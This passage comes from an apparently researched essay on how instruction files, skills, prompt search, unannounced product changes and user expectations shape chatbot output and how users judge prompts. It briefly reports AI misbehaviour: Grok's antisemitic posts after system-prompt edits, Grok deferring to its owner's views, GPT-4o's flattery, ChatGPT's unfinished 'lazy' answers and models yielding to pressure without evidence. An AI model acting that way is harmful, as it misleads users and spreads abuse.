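The figures are average changes compared with having no file. None of the changes in the share of tasks solved was statistically significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons, so the evidence is modest.

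The agents responded to the files by running more tests and by searching and reading more of the project, which explains much of the extra cost. Many files included an overview of the project's folders, as is often recommended, but agents with a file generally took as many steps to reach the code that needed changing as agents without one. An agent can find its way around a project by searching it, so an overview mostly repeats what the agent would learn anyway.

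Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, instead found that instruction files reduced completion time and output. They gave Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, 124 small tasks from ten projects. With the developers' AGENTS.md, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and the median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. Median total token use hardly changed, because most of the tokens were input. They didn't test whether the code was correct, although they inspected 50 results to rule out empty or trivial ones. They also selected files that covered the project's conventions, structure and purpose, so these files may have been better than average.

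Random variation between runs could explain some of the disagreement about cost. Griffiths (2026), in *Measuring AGENTS.md*, gave GitHub's Copilot agent a task with and without a twelve-line file. In a single run of each, the file seemed to make the agent 44% slower, but over five runs of each, the median time was about 10% shorter with the file. Griffiths tested only two tasks in one project, and the foundation that looks after the format published the results.

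Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated each task three times. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 solved 56% of its attempts with AGENTS.md in its system prompt and 53% without it. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 57% with the file and 59% without it. Letting the agents look up topics in a wiki instead didn't help either. Khatri concludes that any effect is smaller than 10 percentage points for Claude and 15 for Codex. That is too confident for experiments with only 15 and 17 tasks, since in Khatri's own simulation, an experiment of this size would miss a true effect of 30 points more than 40% of the time.

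The failed attempts are more informative than the averages. In the cases that came closest to passing, the agent usually knew enough about the project but made a mistake in the work itself. In one, it built a whole optimisation feature but introduced a bug that a description of the project wouldn't have prevented.

### Project facts and general advice

One of Khatri's three projects had an instruction file with a warning that the project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude ran the whole suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its working time fell by 23%. This result covers only five tasks, wasn't statistically significant and came from an unplanned analysis. The warning is still a convincing explanation, because Claude could hardly have guessed how slow the tests were before running them.

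In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of information on a larger scale. They traced the revisions of 3,159 shared skills, picked out rules that people had added, and wrote requests for which those rules mattered. In one skill for organising notes, the new rule named an index file that the agent must read. The 16 open models named that file in none of 80 answers with the old version and in 43 of 80 with the new one. Across all tested rules, adding the rule raised compliance by an average of 41 percentage points.

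The gains came mainly from rules that named a command or file path the old skill hadn't mentioned, so part of the measured gain is the model repeating a name it was shown. When agents carried out whole tasks and people judged the results without knowing which version the agent had used, correctness rose less, by 10 points. Wang and colleagues also chose requests that needed the rule, so the average benefit in everyday work would be smaller.

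Evidence for general advice, such as "follow the existing code style", is weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested such rules using Claude Code with Opus 4.6. They first ran 500 tasks three times each without rules and kept the 58 that the agent solved once or twice, since rules had the best chance of making a difference there. They then changed only the contents of CLAUDE.md:

| Contents of CLAUDE.md | Tasks solved |
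|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| Hand-written best practices | 63.8% |
| Random rule files from GitHub | 63.8% |
| Popular rule files | 60.3% |
| Rules for the wrong kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Rules for the right kind of programming | 56.9% |
| Popular rules with the sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Files in their original format | 56.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that having rules helps and that their content hardly matters, perhaps because any instructions make the agent more careful. No single set of rules does significantly better than having none, so they rely on all seven sets doing better, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent. But all seven comparisons use the same 58 runs without rules, so if those runs happened to go badly, every set of rules would look helpful.

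That may be what happened. In Zhang and colleagues' next experiment, on the same tasks, the agent solved 60.3% without any rules, while the seven sets of rules in the table average 59.6%. They acknowledge that the two baselines differ and attribute part of the difference to random variation, but the difference could account for the whole effect.

The paper's other main claim is that prohibitions help and positive instructions hurt. Zhang and colleagues removed 18 general rules one at a time and tested the agent on 35 tasks. Removing any one of three rules, all prohibitions, lowered the success rate by more than 5 percentage points, while removing any one of four others, all positive instructions, raised it by more than 5. The largest change was a fall of 20 points, or seven tasks, when they removed "Do not refactor unrelated code". No other change was statistically significant, and this one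 would not have been after a correction for testing 18 rules. The overall pattern is significant when counting only changes of more than 5 points (p = 0.029), but not when the analysis uses the size of every change (p ≈ 0.13).

The experiment's tests of individual rules also left out project-specific ones, so they can't show that an agent would do as well without the right test command. According to Wang and colleagues, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found no effect of file structure on how well agents followed instructions.

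### Shared skills

Skills have produced larger gains than instruction files, partly because the tasks need specialised knowledge. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks from eight fields. Skills that people had selected for each task raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4 to 26 points. The gain was 29 points in natural science but only 12 in software engineering, where models have presumably already learned more of the standard procedures.

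The average is probably too high for an arbitrary task, because the reviewers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. That selection can't explain what happened when three of the agents wrote their own skills before starting:

| Agent | With selected skills | With its own skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
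| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

Li and colleagues found that the agents sometimes never opened the skills they had written, used up effort writing them, or confidently wrote down wrong information. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in finance, where selected skills raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528 and self-written ones only to 0.371. The selected skills helped most where they contained working solvers for the calculations. An agent can run a tested solver instead of only reading advice, so not all of a skill's benefit comes from its wording.

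A model that writes instructions for itself without testing them can add little to what it already knows. People can add facts the model doesn't know, though the quality of public skills varies widely. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tested 98 public skills on real software projects and found that only a few helped. The best skill raised performance by 17.7 points, while the worst lowered it by 17.0 because the agent followed the skill's template instead of the explicit instructions for the task. Both figures may be partly due to chance, since they are the extremes of a large set.

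Agents don't always use a good skill when one is available. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that results got substantially worse when agents had to choose for themselves among competing skills. Claude loaded skills in 62% of cases when they came with the task, and in 44% when it had to search a collection of 34,000. Wang and colleagues similarly found that agents kept only about half of the gain in required actions when they decided for themselves whether to open the skill. Opening a skill increased the tokens used for a task by about 50%.

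### Automatic prompt search

A model's first draft of a prompt may be poor, but a program can test hundreds of drafts and keep the best. This is automatic prompt search. For each candidate instruction x, the program runs a model on n example questions and calculates

score(x) = (number of examples answered correctly with x) / n

It then gives a language model the best instructions and their scores, prompts it for new ones, scores those, and repeats. The model that answers the questions doesn't change. EmotionRL chose a different sentence for each question, whereas prompt search usually looks for one wording that suits a whole task.

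Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced a well-known version called OPRO in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. In one experiment, they searched for an instruction that would help PaLM 2-L, a Google model, with the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. An instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2-L proposed the wordings, the best of which was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."

The search doesn't show that models respond to being calmed down. Half of the sentence is a step-by-step prompt, which Kojima and colleagues had already found to be very effective on arithmetic with an older model. Isolating the effect of the deep breath would require comparing the full sentence with "Work on this problem step-by-step." The model that answered the questions also had no instruction tuning, unlike the models in chat products. Someone who pastes the phrase into ChatGPT is using it on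 a different kind of model, and probably on a different kind of task.

The search also depends on the model that proposes the wordings. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated the method with three Llama 2 models and Gemini Pro and argued that small models have limited ability as optimizers. Each search ran for 100 rounds, and in each round the proposing model received the 20 best instructions so far, with their scores, and wrote eight new ones.

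The proposing model can see from a score that an instruction failed, but not why. More recent methods also give it records of the attempts. *GEPA* (2025) has a language model use these records to describe in words what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. The name stands for "Genetic-Pareto". "Genetic" refers to producing new prompts from earlier ones, and "Pareto" to keeping several prompts with different strengths instead of only the one with the highest average score. A prompt that solves a few problems the others miss can therefore be kept and used to produce later versions.

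On six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO, a method that retrains the model, by 6% on average and by up to 20%, while using as few as one thirty-fifth as many trial runs. It also beat MIPROv2, a leading prompt optimizer, by more than 10%, including a gain of 12 percentage points in accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so that gain amounts to about four problems, and the results across all six tasks are better evidence than the result on any one.

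The same approach works on instruction files. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes RuleEvolve, which searches for rules for coding agents. On one benchmark with GPT-5 mini, the evolved rules gave a pass rate of 46%, against 31% for human-written rules, and used nearly 40% fewer tokens. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the agent solved 99% with the evolved rules, and the main change was that its average solution shrank from 21.7 lines of code to 12.7. Unlike the agents that wrote skills for themselves and did worse, RuleEvolve could test its rules before keeping them.

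### Why the winning score is too high

As with the best of the 11 emotional phrases, the highest score in a prompt search is partly luck. Suppose that K instructions all have the same true accuracy p, and that the program scores each on a separate set of n examples. The best score will be roughly

p + m × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where m is the expected maximum of K random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.9 for 20 instructions and 3.2 for 800, the number of proposals in one *Revisiting OPRO* search. If every instruction is right 70% of the time and the program uses 100 examples, the best of 20 will seem to score nearly 79%, and the best of 800 nearly 85%. In practice the instructions usually share the same examples, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. This reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

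The remedy is to test the winning prompt on examples that played no part in the search. Yang and colleagues reported accuracy on GSM8K's test questions, so the success of their phrase wasn't just luck on the examples used to find it. But testing a phrase on more arithmetic problems doesn't show whether it helps with an email or a contract.

People who trade prompts online run a similar search by hand, usually without testing the best prompt on new examples. Some of the phrases they find seem to work only by chance, while others may help, but only with the model and task where someone found them.

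### Whether tuned prompts transfer

A prompt could transfer between models because it supplies information that all of them need. For example, if a project keeps its index in an unusual folder, every model needs the path. The rules that Wang and colleagues added improved compliance in all 21 models they tested, and older and newer generations gained by similar amounts.

Wording that works by tipping a close decision is less likely to transfer between models, because which decisions are close varies from model to model. Of the 15 tasks that Khatri gave to both agents, six were borderline for only one agent, which sometimes passed and sometimes failed them. The prompt layouts that Sclar and colleagues tested also transferred poorly.

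Gloaguen and colleagues found that neither using a stronger model to write an instruction file nor using a prompt designed for the agent reliably produced a better file. They tested transfer by giving GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder files that stronger models had written. Success was about 2% higher on the well-known projects and about 3% lower on the lesser-known ones than with the files the two models had written for themselves. Claude Code did better with files generated using Codex's prompt than with files generated using its own.

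An instruction file that suits one model may not suit the next. Developers revise their prompting advice as models change, and Claude Code now has a command that checks a project's instruction files for problems including "instructions written for older models".

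## What happens to a prompt when the product changes

A saved prompt can start giving different answers even though nobody has edited it. The company behind a product can replace the model, rewrite the system prompt, lower the default reasoning effort or change how it assigns requests to models. Memory features save facts from earlier conversations and add them to later ones, so the context changes as a person uses the product. Bugs in the software around the model can delete part of the context. Users rarely hear about these changes as they happen.

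Some product changes affect what a prompt is allowed to produce. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes how Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude at first permitted creative writing with sexual or violent themes, within limits, and a few months later prohibited graphic content of both kinds. After the change, a story prompt that used to work could fail.

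### Changes with little or no notice

Asking the same questions every day is one way to detect unannounced changes. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) did this through ordinary chat interfaces from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Twice a day, five configurations of Mistral, Gemini and Claude scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents (−5 to +5) and 15 hypothetical reforms (1 to 5). They also gave a confidence score from 1 to 5 and a short comment for each. Every run used a new temporary chat so that earlier conversations couldn't affect the answers.

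Vasilyev found three changes in the products:

| Product | Dates | What a user could see | What changed in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Think mode | From 27 September | A renamed option, then no separate Think option | Comments on the actions nearly tripled in length, and average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days from 18 to 24 September | Nothing, unless they asked the model when its knowledge ended | Comments grew 16% longer, and the reforms got lower scores |
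| Claude Opus 5, high effort | Five days from 15 to 21 September | Nothing | Scores of zero for the actions rose from 0.3% to 8.0%, and words of doubt became twice as common |

Mistral had moved the account to a new version of its product without stating which model it used. The cause of the Opus change is unknown. The change ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month.

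The evidence for the Sonnet change is stronger than the evidence for the Opus one. Vasilyev picked out the unusual Opus days after seeing the scores, although the answers before and after the release of Opus 5.5 also differ significantly when all days are included. Vasilyev identified the unusual Sonnet days by the model's stated knowledge cutoff, which was usually January 2026 but was August on those six days. On 22 September, in the middle of the episode, the model gave January again, and both the length of its comments and its ratings of how contested the reforms were returned to normal for that day.

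Apart from these episodes, the products were fairly steady. Two runs of the same prompt on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points per action. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions each day. For every product except Mistral, waiting another 24 days added only 0.06 to 0.14 points. Reordering the list therefore seems to have changed the scores about as much as several weeks of ordinary drift did.

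### Faults in Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, all of which the company had reversed or fixed by 20 April.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long delays had made the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product, but most users kept the new default. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April after complaints.

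The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third change, made on 16 April, was a line in the system prompt telling Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks and found no harm. It then ran broader tests, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the line four days after adding it. A 3% drop on one of several evaluations could be partly due to chance, so this is the least certain of the three causes.

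The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic's staff couldn't reproduce the problems at first. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models were not to blame. Anthropic also reports that the faults did not affect its API, which developers use to connect their own programs to Claude. A prompt could therefore have worked normally when tested through the API while giving poor results in Claude Code.

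Users can also misjudge a prompt when a company fixes a fault in its product. Neumann and colleagues note that OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025 to reduce the model's flattery quickly. Someone who pasted in a popular prompt against flattery just as this edit took effect would probably have credited that prompt with the improvement. Alternating between the user's old and new prompts on the same day avoids most of this confusion.

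### The edits to Grok's system prompt

xAI publishes the system prompt for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, so outsiders can compare the dates of edits with changes in behaviour. Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The new instructions also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. By the morning of 8 July, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported, users were complaining about its politics. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler that day, and xAI paused its replies in the evening. On 9 July, xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness.

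xAI blamed the posts on a separate update to code that ran before the request reached the model, so one sentence may not have caused them. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and xAI says it was active for 16 hours. xAI says obsolete code made Grok susceptible to posts by X users, including extremist ones. The Decoder reports that this code had put old instructions into Grok's system prompt that led it to mirror the tone of those posts and told it not to shy away from politically incorrect statements.

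The deliberate edit and the accidental one therefore overlapped in time and content, and it is impossible to tell from the posts alone how much each contributed. xAI had a reason to prefer to blame a fault. However, it evidently did not think permission to be politically incorrect was the main problem, because it added a similar line on 12 July.

xAI edited the prompt again on 15 July, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, who owns the company, or of xAI. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), Grok 4 had responded to "What do you think?" by searching for what Musk or xAI had said on the topic.

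The New York Times tested Grok more systematically by asking it political questions at different times. The Decoder reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. These tests are better evidence of a general shift than a few notorious posts, although they can't separate the effects of individual edits.

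### The winter-break theory

In late 2023, many users thought ChatGPT had become lazy, because it gave simplified answers or left them to do the work themselves. OpenAI (2023) replied on 8 December that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November and that the change "certainly isn't intentional". According to CIO Dive, OpenAI later explained that separate training runs on the same data can produce noticeably different models, and that a decline can be hard to find because it may affect only some prompts.

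ChatGPT's system prompt contained the date, and users suggested that the model might have learned to imitate people, who tend to work less in December. Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal data company, tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with two system prompts, one setting the date in May and the other in December. In the results that Willison reproduces, the 477 completions for May averaged 4,298 in length, probably in characters, and the 477 for December averaged 4,086, about 5% less. A t-test gave a p-value of about 0.0000002.

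Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, found no significant difference in response lengths. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* attributes his disagreement with Lynch to the choice of statistical test. Arawjo said Lynch's t-test was invalid because response lengths don't follow a bell curve, and he used a test suited to such data.

This can't easily explain the disagreement. A t-test compares averages, and averages of 477 completions follow a bell curve closely unless a few extreme values dominate. Lynch's p-value implies that the difference was about five times its standard error, a wide margin. Sample size could also explain the disagreement. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630, so a repeat would need roughly 140 completions for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting the same difference.

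Even if the difference was real, it didn't establish the theory. Lynch compared two months on one task, and many other small changes to a system prompt might alter the average length by 5%. A 5% reduction is also too small to explain refusals and unfinished work. Nagpaul (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'* that Altman announced an improvement in February 2024. A seasonal effect would also have ended by then, so the timing doesn't help decide between the explanations.

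A more thorough experiment found that the date does affect answers, but not by making models lazier in winter. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only the date in the system prompts of six open models, using nine dates from 2024 to 2026 and always taking the model's most likely token. Across 24 combinations of model and benchmark, switching between two dates typically changed 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, while total accuracy moved by only 2.3 points. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3% of answers.

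The dates that had the most influence also differed between models. January dates had an unusually large effect on Llama-3.2-3B's output, while the year mattered more for Mistral's model. None of the realistic dates significantly lowered any model's accuracy, although each benchmark had only 96 questions, too few to rule out small losses. The largest model tested had 24 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading products. Still, someone who repeats a prompt the next day may get a different answer partly because the hidden date has changed.

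### Advice that developers have reversed

Developers also change their prompting advice. In 2025, Anthropic suggested encouraging Claude 4 with "Don't hold back. Give it your all." in requests for web page designs. Its current guide, *Prompting best practices*, recommends calmer wording for instructions about tools. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did, so a warning in capitals that once made a model use an underused tool can now make it overuse that tool.

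OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, from April 2026, similarly says that old prompts often specify too much of the process because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. With GPT-5.5, the extra detail can narrow the model's search for a solution or make its answers mechanical. Willison (2026) quotes the company's advice to treat GPT-5.5 as "a new model family to tune for" and to start with the smallest prompt that does the job.

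Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes the largest cut. The company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The table combines advice from both companies:

| Earlier practice | Current advice | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." | "Use this tool when..." | Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may overuse the tool |
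| Prescribe each step of the process | State the outcome and how to judge success | GPT-5.5 needs less guidance |
| Forbid most comments in code | Match the style of the surrounding code | Newer Claude models have better judgement |
| Show examples of how to use a tool | Design the tool so that its use is clear | Examples limit what newer Claude models try |
| Repeat important instructions | Give them once, in the tool's description | Older Claude models sometimes needed the repetition |

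The 80% cut is good evidence that most of the old text had become unnecessary, at least for coding. It doesn't show that the text was harmful, and a result of "no measurable loss" depends on what the evaluations can detect. In April, Anthropic's usual tests had missed the possible harm from the line about response length.

Neither company's advice directly reverses "think step by step". OpenAI's advice to "reduce or remove detailed step-by-step process guidance" is about prompts that tell the model which steps to take, whereas "think step by step" leaves the steps to the model. The phrase is less necessary now because several current Claude models always have reasoning switched on, with the amount depending on the effort setting and the difficulty of the request. The original method also no longer works on newer Claude models. Kojima and colleagues put the phrase at the start of the model's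 answer, and Anthropic's API has returned an error for such requests since Claude 4.6.

Other advice has survived or come back. Anthropic still recommends examples for controlling the format and tone of an answer, although it now discourages them for tools. It also recommends explaining the reason for a rule. Instead of writing "NEVER use ellipses", a developer can tell the model that software will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. Role definitions, which had gone out of fashion, are back at the top of OpenAI's recommended prompt structure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*.

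A new model doesn't always need a new prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 works well with prompts written for Opus 4.8, while the company's guide to Fable 5 warns that the same prompts may need updating. Users who copy a template from a forum often can't tell which model its author wrote it for.

### What users know about system prompts

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 English-speaking AI users about system prompts. About 43% knew that system prompts existed, 45% had suspected it and 12% had no idea. Awareness is probably lower among the general public, since 44% of the participants used AI at least once a day.

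The researchers also collected 1,309 system prompts, some from companies and many from public collections of leaked or shared prompts. The nine that Anthropic had published averaged about 11,700 characters, nearly eight times the limit for custom instructions on ChatGPT's free plan.

About 68% of participants definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts, and another 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as when the model gives medical or legal advice or refuses a harmless request. Sixty percent wanted to see the information when they first use a product, and 55% wanted to see it when the system is updated. Participants disagreed about how much to see, and the two most popular choices were the complete prompt and a summary. Most (73%) also accepted that publishing system prompts could create security risks.

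Participants worried most that a company could use the system prompt to build in a biased view of the world, as users accused xAI of doing. About 79% wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it freely. More wanted to set preferences or choose from ready-made options, and some feared their edits would make the answers worse.

These are stated preferences, and people may ask for information they would never read. Neumann and colleagues cite earlier research showing that most users don't change default settings. They also point out that models don't always follow their system prompts, so publishing a prompt doesn't fully reveal its effects. Notices of system prompt changes would have helped Grok's users in July 2025, but would not have warned anyone about the Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning.

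## How expectation shapes users' judgement of a prompt

Unannounced product changes can make a good prompt seem to fail. Users' expectations can also mislead them, by making a useless prompt seem to work. Someone who tries a popular prompt has usually just read that it works, and knows which prompt produced the answer they are judging. Most experiments on this bias have used other products said to contain AI. There is also a large observational study of shared prompts, about a task that no prompt can make a model do.

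### Prompts that tell fortunes

*Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) studies people who use the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to tell fortunes. It draws on 232 posts and 23,340 comments from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network similar to Instagram, and on interviews with 26 users and 6 professional diviners. People asked about love, exams, jobs, lottery numbers and lost earphones. A typical prompt tells the model to act as a master of Bazi, a traditional system for reading a person's fate from their time of birth, and to follow the method strictly.

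In most topics, between 10% and 25% of the posts and comments asked for, shared or discussed prompts. Users begged for the prompts behind impressive readings and tried different templates on the same birth date. One person told a disappointed lottery player to "keep correcting and refining it". Another suggested asking for combinations of numbers because expecting the exact winning ones was unrealistic.

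About 43% of the posts and comments expressed belief in the readings, 18% expressed disbelief, and the rest were neutral or unclear. Of those that expressed either view, 71% expressed belief.

A user who revises a prompt for an ordinary task and reports better answers may well be right. A fuller prompt can also help a model guess a user's character or likely career, since it gives the model more facts. But no wording can give a model access to the result of a random draw, such as next week's lottery numbers, so a belief that one template predicts them better than another must come from something other than the template's accuracy. In one template that Li and colleagues reproduce, the user asks for the exact minute at which to draw for a prize in a video game. The template also notes that the game guarantees the prize within a set number of draws, so a player who keeps drawing will win it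 regardless of the model's answer.

Many users checked their readings by asking the same question again in a new chat, and some gave up when the answers differed ("three tries, three different answers"). Others put the question to several models. One person concluded that a career reading "should be accurate" because DeepSeek, Doubao and Gemini gave broadly similar answers.

Disagreement between models is good evidence against a prediction, because two contradictory readings can't both be right. Agreement is much weaker evidence for one, because the models have probably learned from many of the same texts about Bazi and may reach the same unfounded conclusion by applying the same rules to the same birth date. Another user pasted Gemini's criticisms into DeepSeek and, when DeepSeek conceded, decided that Gemini knew slightly more. But the experiments on sycophancy found that models often change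 their answers under pressure without any new evidence.

Li and colleagues attribute the apparent accuracy partly to the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept a vague description as a precise account of themselves, and partly to selective memory. One interviewee's boyfriend regularly drew tarot cards and asked DeepSeek whether he had just earned a traffic ticket. Sometimes it predicted a ticket, sometimes it told him he was fine, and sometimes it suggested that the police had seen him but were too lazy to act. The couple found it "incredibly accurate". The answer about lazy police is correct whenever no ticket arrives, and if tickets are rare, almost any reassuring answer will usually be correct too.

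When a reading failed, users often blamed the prompt or the model instead of the method. Someone who got two different results from the same birth date was advised to try again with GPT. Users keep searching for a better prompt because they take a failure to mean only that they haven't found the right wording yet.

We can't tell from the figures how common such beliefs are, because people who think fortune-telling is nonsense rarely comment on posts about it, and the site promotes posts that attract a strong reaction. DeepSeek itself classified the comments, and its agreement with human coders was only moderate to substantial. The study also didn't follow individual users to see whether refining a prompt made them more confident in it.

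Fortune-telling is also a poor guide to tasks with checkable answers. A programmer whose code fails its tests knows at once that something is wrong. Even in this study, people who understood Bazi noticed when DeepSeek miscalculated the birth chart, the one part of a reading with a definite right answer. Many everyday requests, such as those for an email or advice, fall between these extremes because the responses vary in quality but users have no clear way to check it.

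### AI assistance that doesn't exist

In an AI placebo experiment, researchers tell people that an AI system is helping them when it is doing nothing. Any difference in people's performance, or in their ratings of the system, must then come from their expectations.

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 75 people unscrambled 40 words without assistance and 40 with an AI that supposedly adjusted the difficulty by reading their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam. The program did not use the webcam image and chose the puzzles at random. People expected to solve about 24 of the 40 with the AI and 21 without it. They solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without it.

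After the task, participants still rated their performance as better with the AI, although the effect size r fell from 0.64 to 0.45 (0.1 is conventionally small and 0.5 large). Some may have been repeating what the researchers had told them. The effect also depended on the experiment's design. In another experiment, 255 people each worked under only one description, and the webcam story had no significant effect on their expectations or their later ratings. A simpler story, in which the program responded to their mistakes, raised both slightly (r = 0.24 and 0.17).

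Warning people about an AI doesn't necessarily remove their optimism. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, had 64 people identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. The researchers told everyone that an AI was on for part of the task and off for the rest, but there was no AI. They told half the participants that the AI had improved earlier users' performance and the other half that it had made it worse.

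Both groups thought they did better with the AI. In their combined estimates from before and after the task, they put their score at 142 out of 200 with it and 130 without it, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Their real accuracy was 90.1% with the AI on and 89.4% with it off, and they responded 7 milliseconds faster with it on. Practice sped up responses more, by 23 milliseconds between the first and second halves of the session.

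Inattentive reading may explain part of the optimism. In an online follow-up, Kloft and colleagues gave 90 people the negative description and required about half of them to pass a comprehension test on it before continuing. That half no longer expected to give more correct answers with the AI, though they still expected to be faster.

These small gains in speed came from the participants, because the AI did nothing. When someone prompts a model, the model writes the answer, and the user's confidence can affect it only through what they type. How users judge the answer is therefore the more relevant outcome, and the evidence on that is mixed.

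von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 people click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. They did this three times, twice with a story about AI assistance. One story described a model that smoothed and sped up the cursor, and the other added a sensor on the user's free hand.

| Measure | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "AI with biosensor" |
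|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Workload afterwards (0 to 100) | 39 | 38 | 36 |
| Usability afterwards (0 to 100) | 83 | 83 | 73 |
| Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

Only the expectations clearly differed. The study was too small to rule out modest effects on the other measures, but the ratings after the task didn't rise as the expectations had. People were more favourable in the interviews, where they described the "predictive AI" mouse as "smoother" and "faster", and one was pleased to make smaller hand movements. Nobody suspected a deception. Online recommendations of prompts are more like these interviews than the questionnaires, since people write them in their own words about something they have already decided they noticed.

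### A placebo effect that shrank

In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) found that people given controls for a social media feed were more satisfied with it, whether or not the controls worked. Fake controls raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. The result was influential, but the effect was much smaller when researchers tested it again.

Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, with 762 American adults who browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had a slider that picked posts at random, and others had no slider. Providing a slider raised satisfaction by an estimated 0.13 points, with a 96% probability that the gain was below 0.45.

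The fake slider had only a small effect, partly because only 28% of the people who had it touched it. Those who used it felt slightly more in control, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues then ran experiments with 123 Twitter users, using methods closer to the original ones, and again found only a small effect.

### Labels on chatbots and advice

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered 173 people a choice between a chatbot labelled with five stars for performance and a poor energy rating, and one labelled with three stars and a good energy rating. Both were GPT-4o mini. The 68 people who chose the three-star model were less satisfied with it (r = 0.26) and thought its answers were worse (r = 0.27), although they sent about as many prompts as the others.

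Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, but the participants picked their own label. People who care about energy use may also judge chatbots differently, and only random assignment could rule out that explanation.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* provides better evidence about labels because the researchers assigned them. In this 2026 study, 500 people rated advice written by either a person or a language model and labelled, correctly or incorrectly, as human or AI. The average quality rating was 3.91 for advice labelled as human and 3.60 for advice labelled as AI, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. The AI label lowered the ratings of AI advice even though people preferred the model's writing overall. The label made no significant difference to some of the other ratings.

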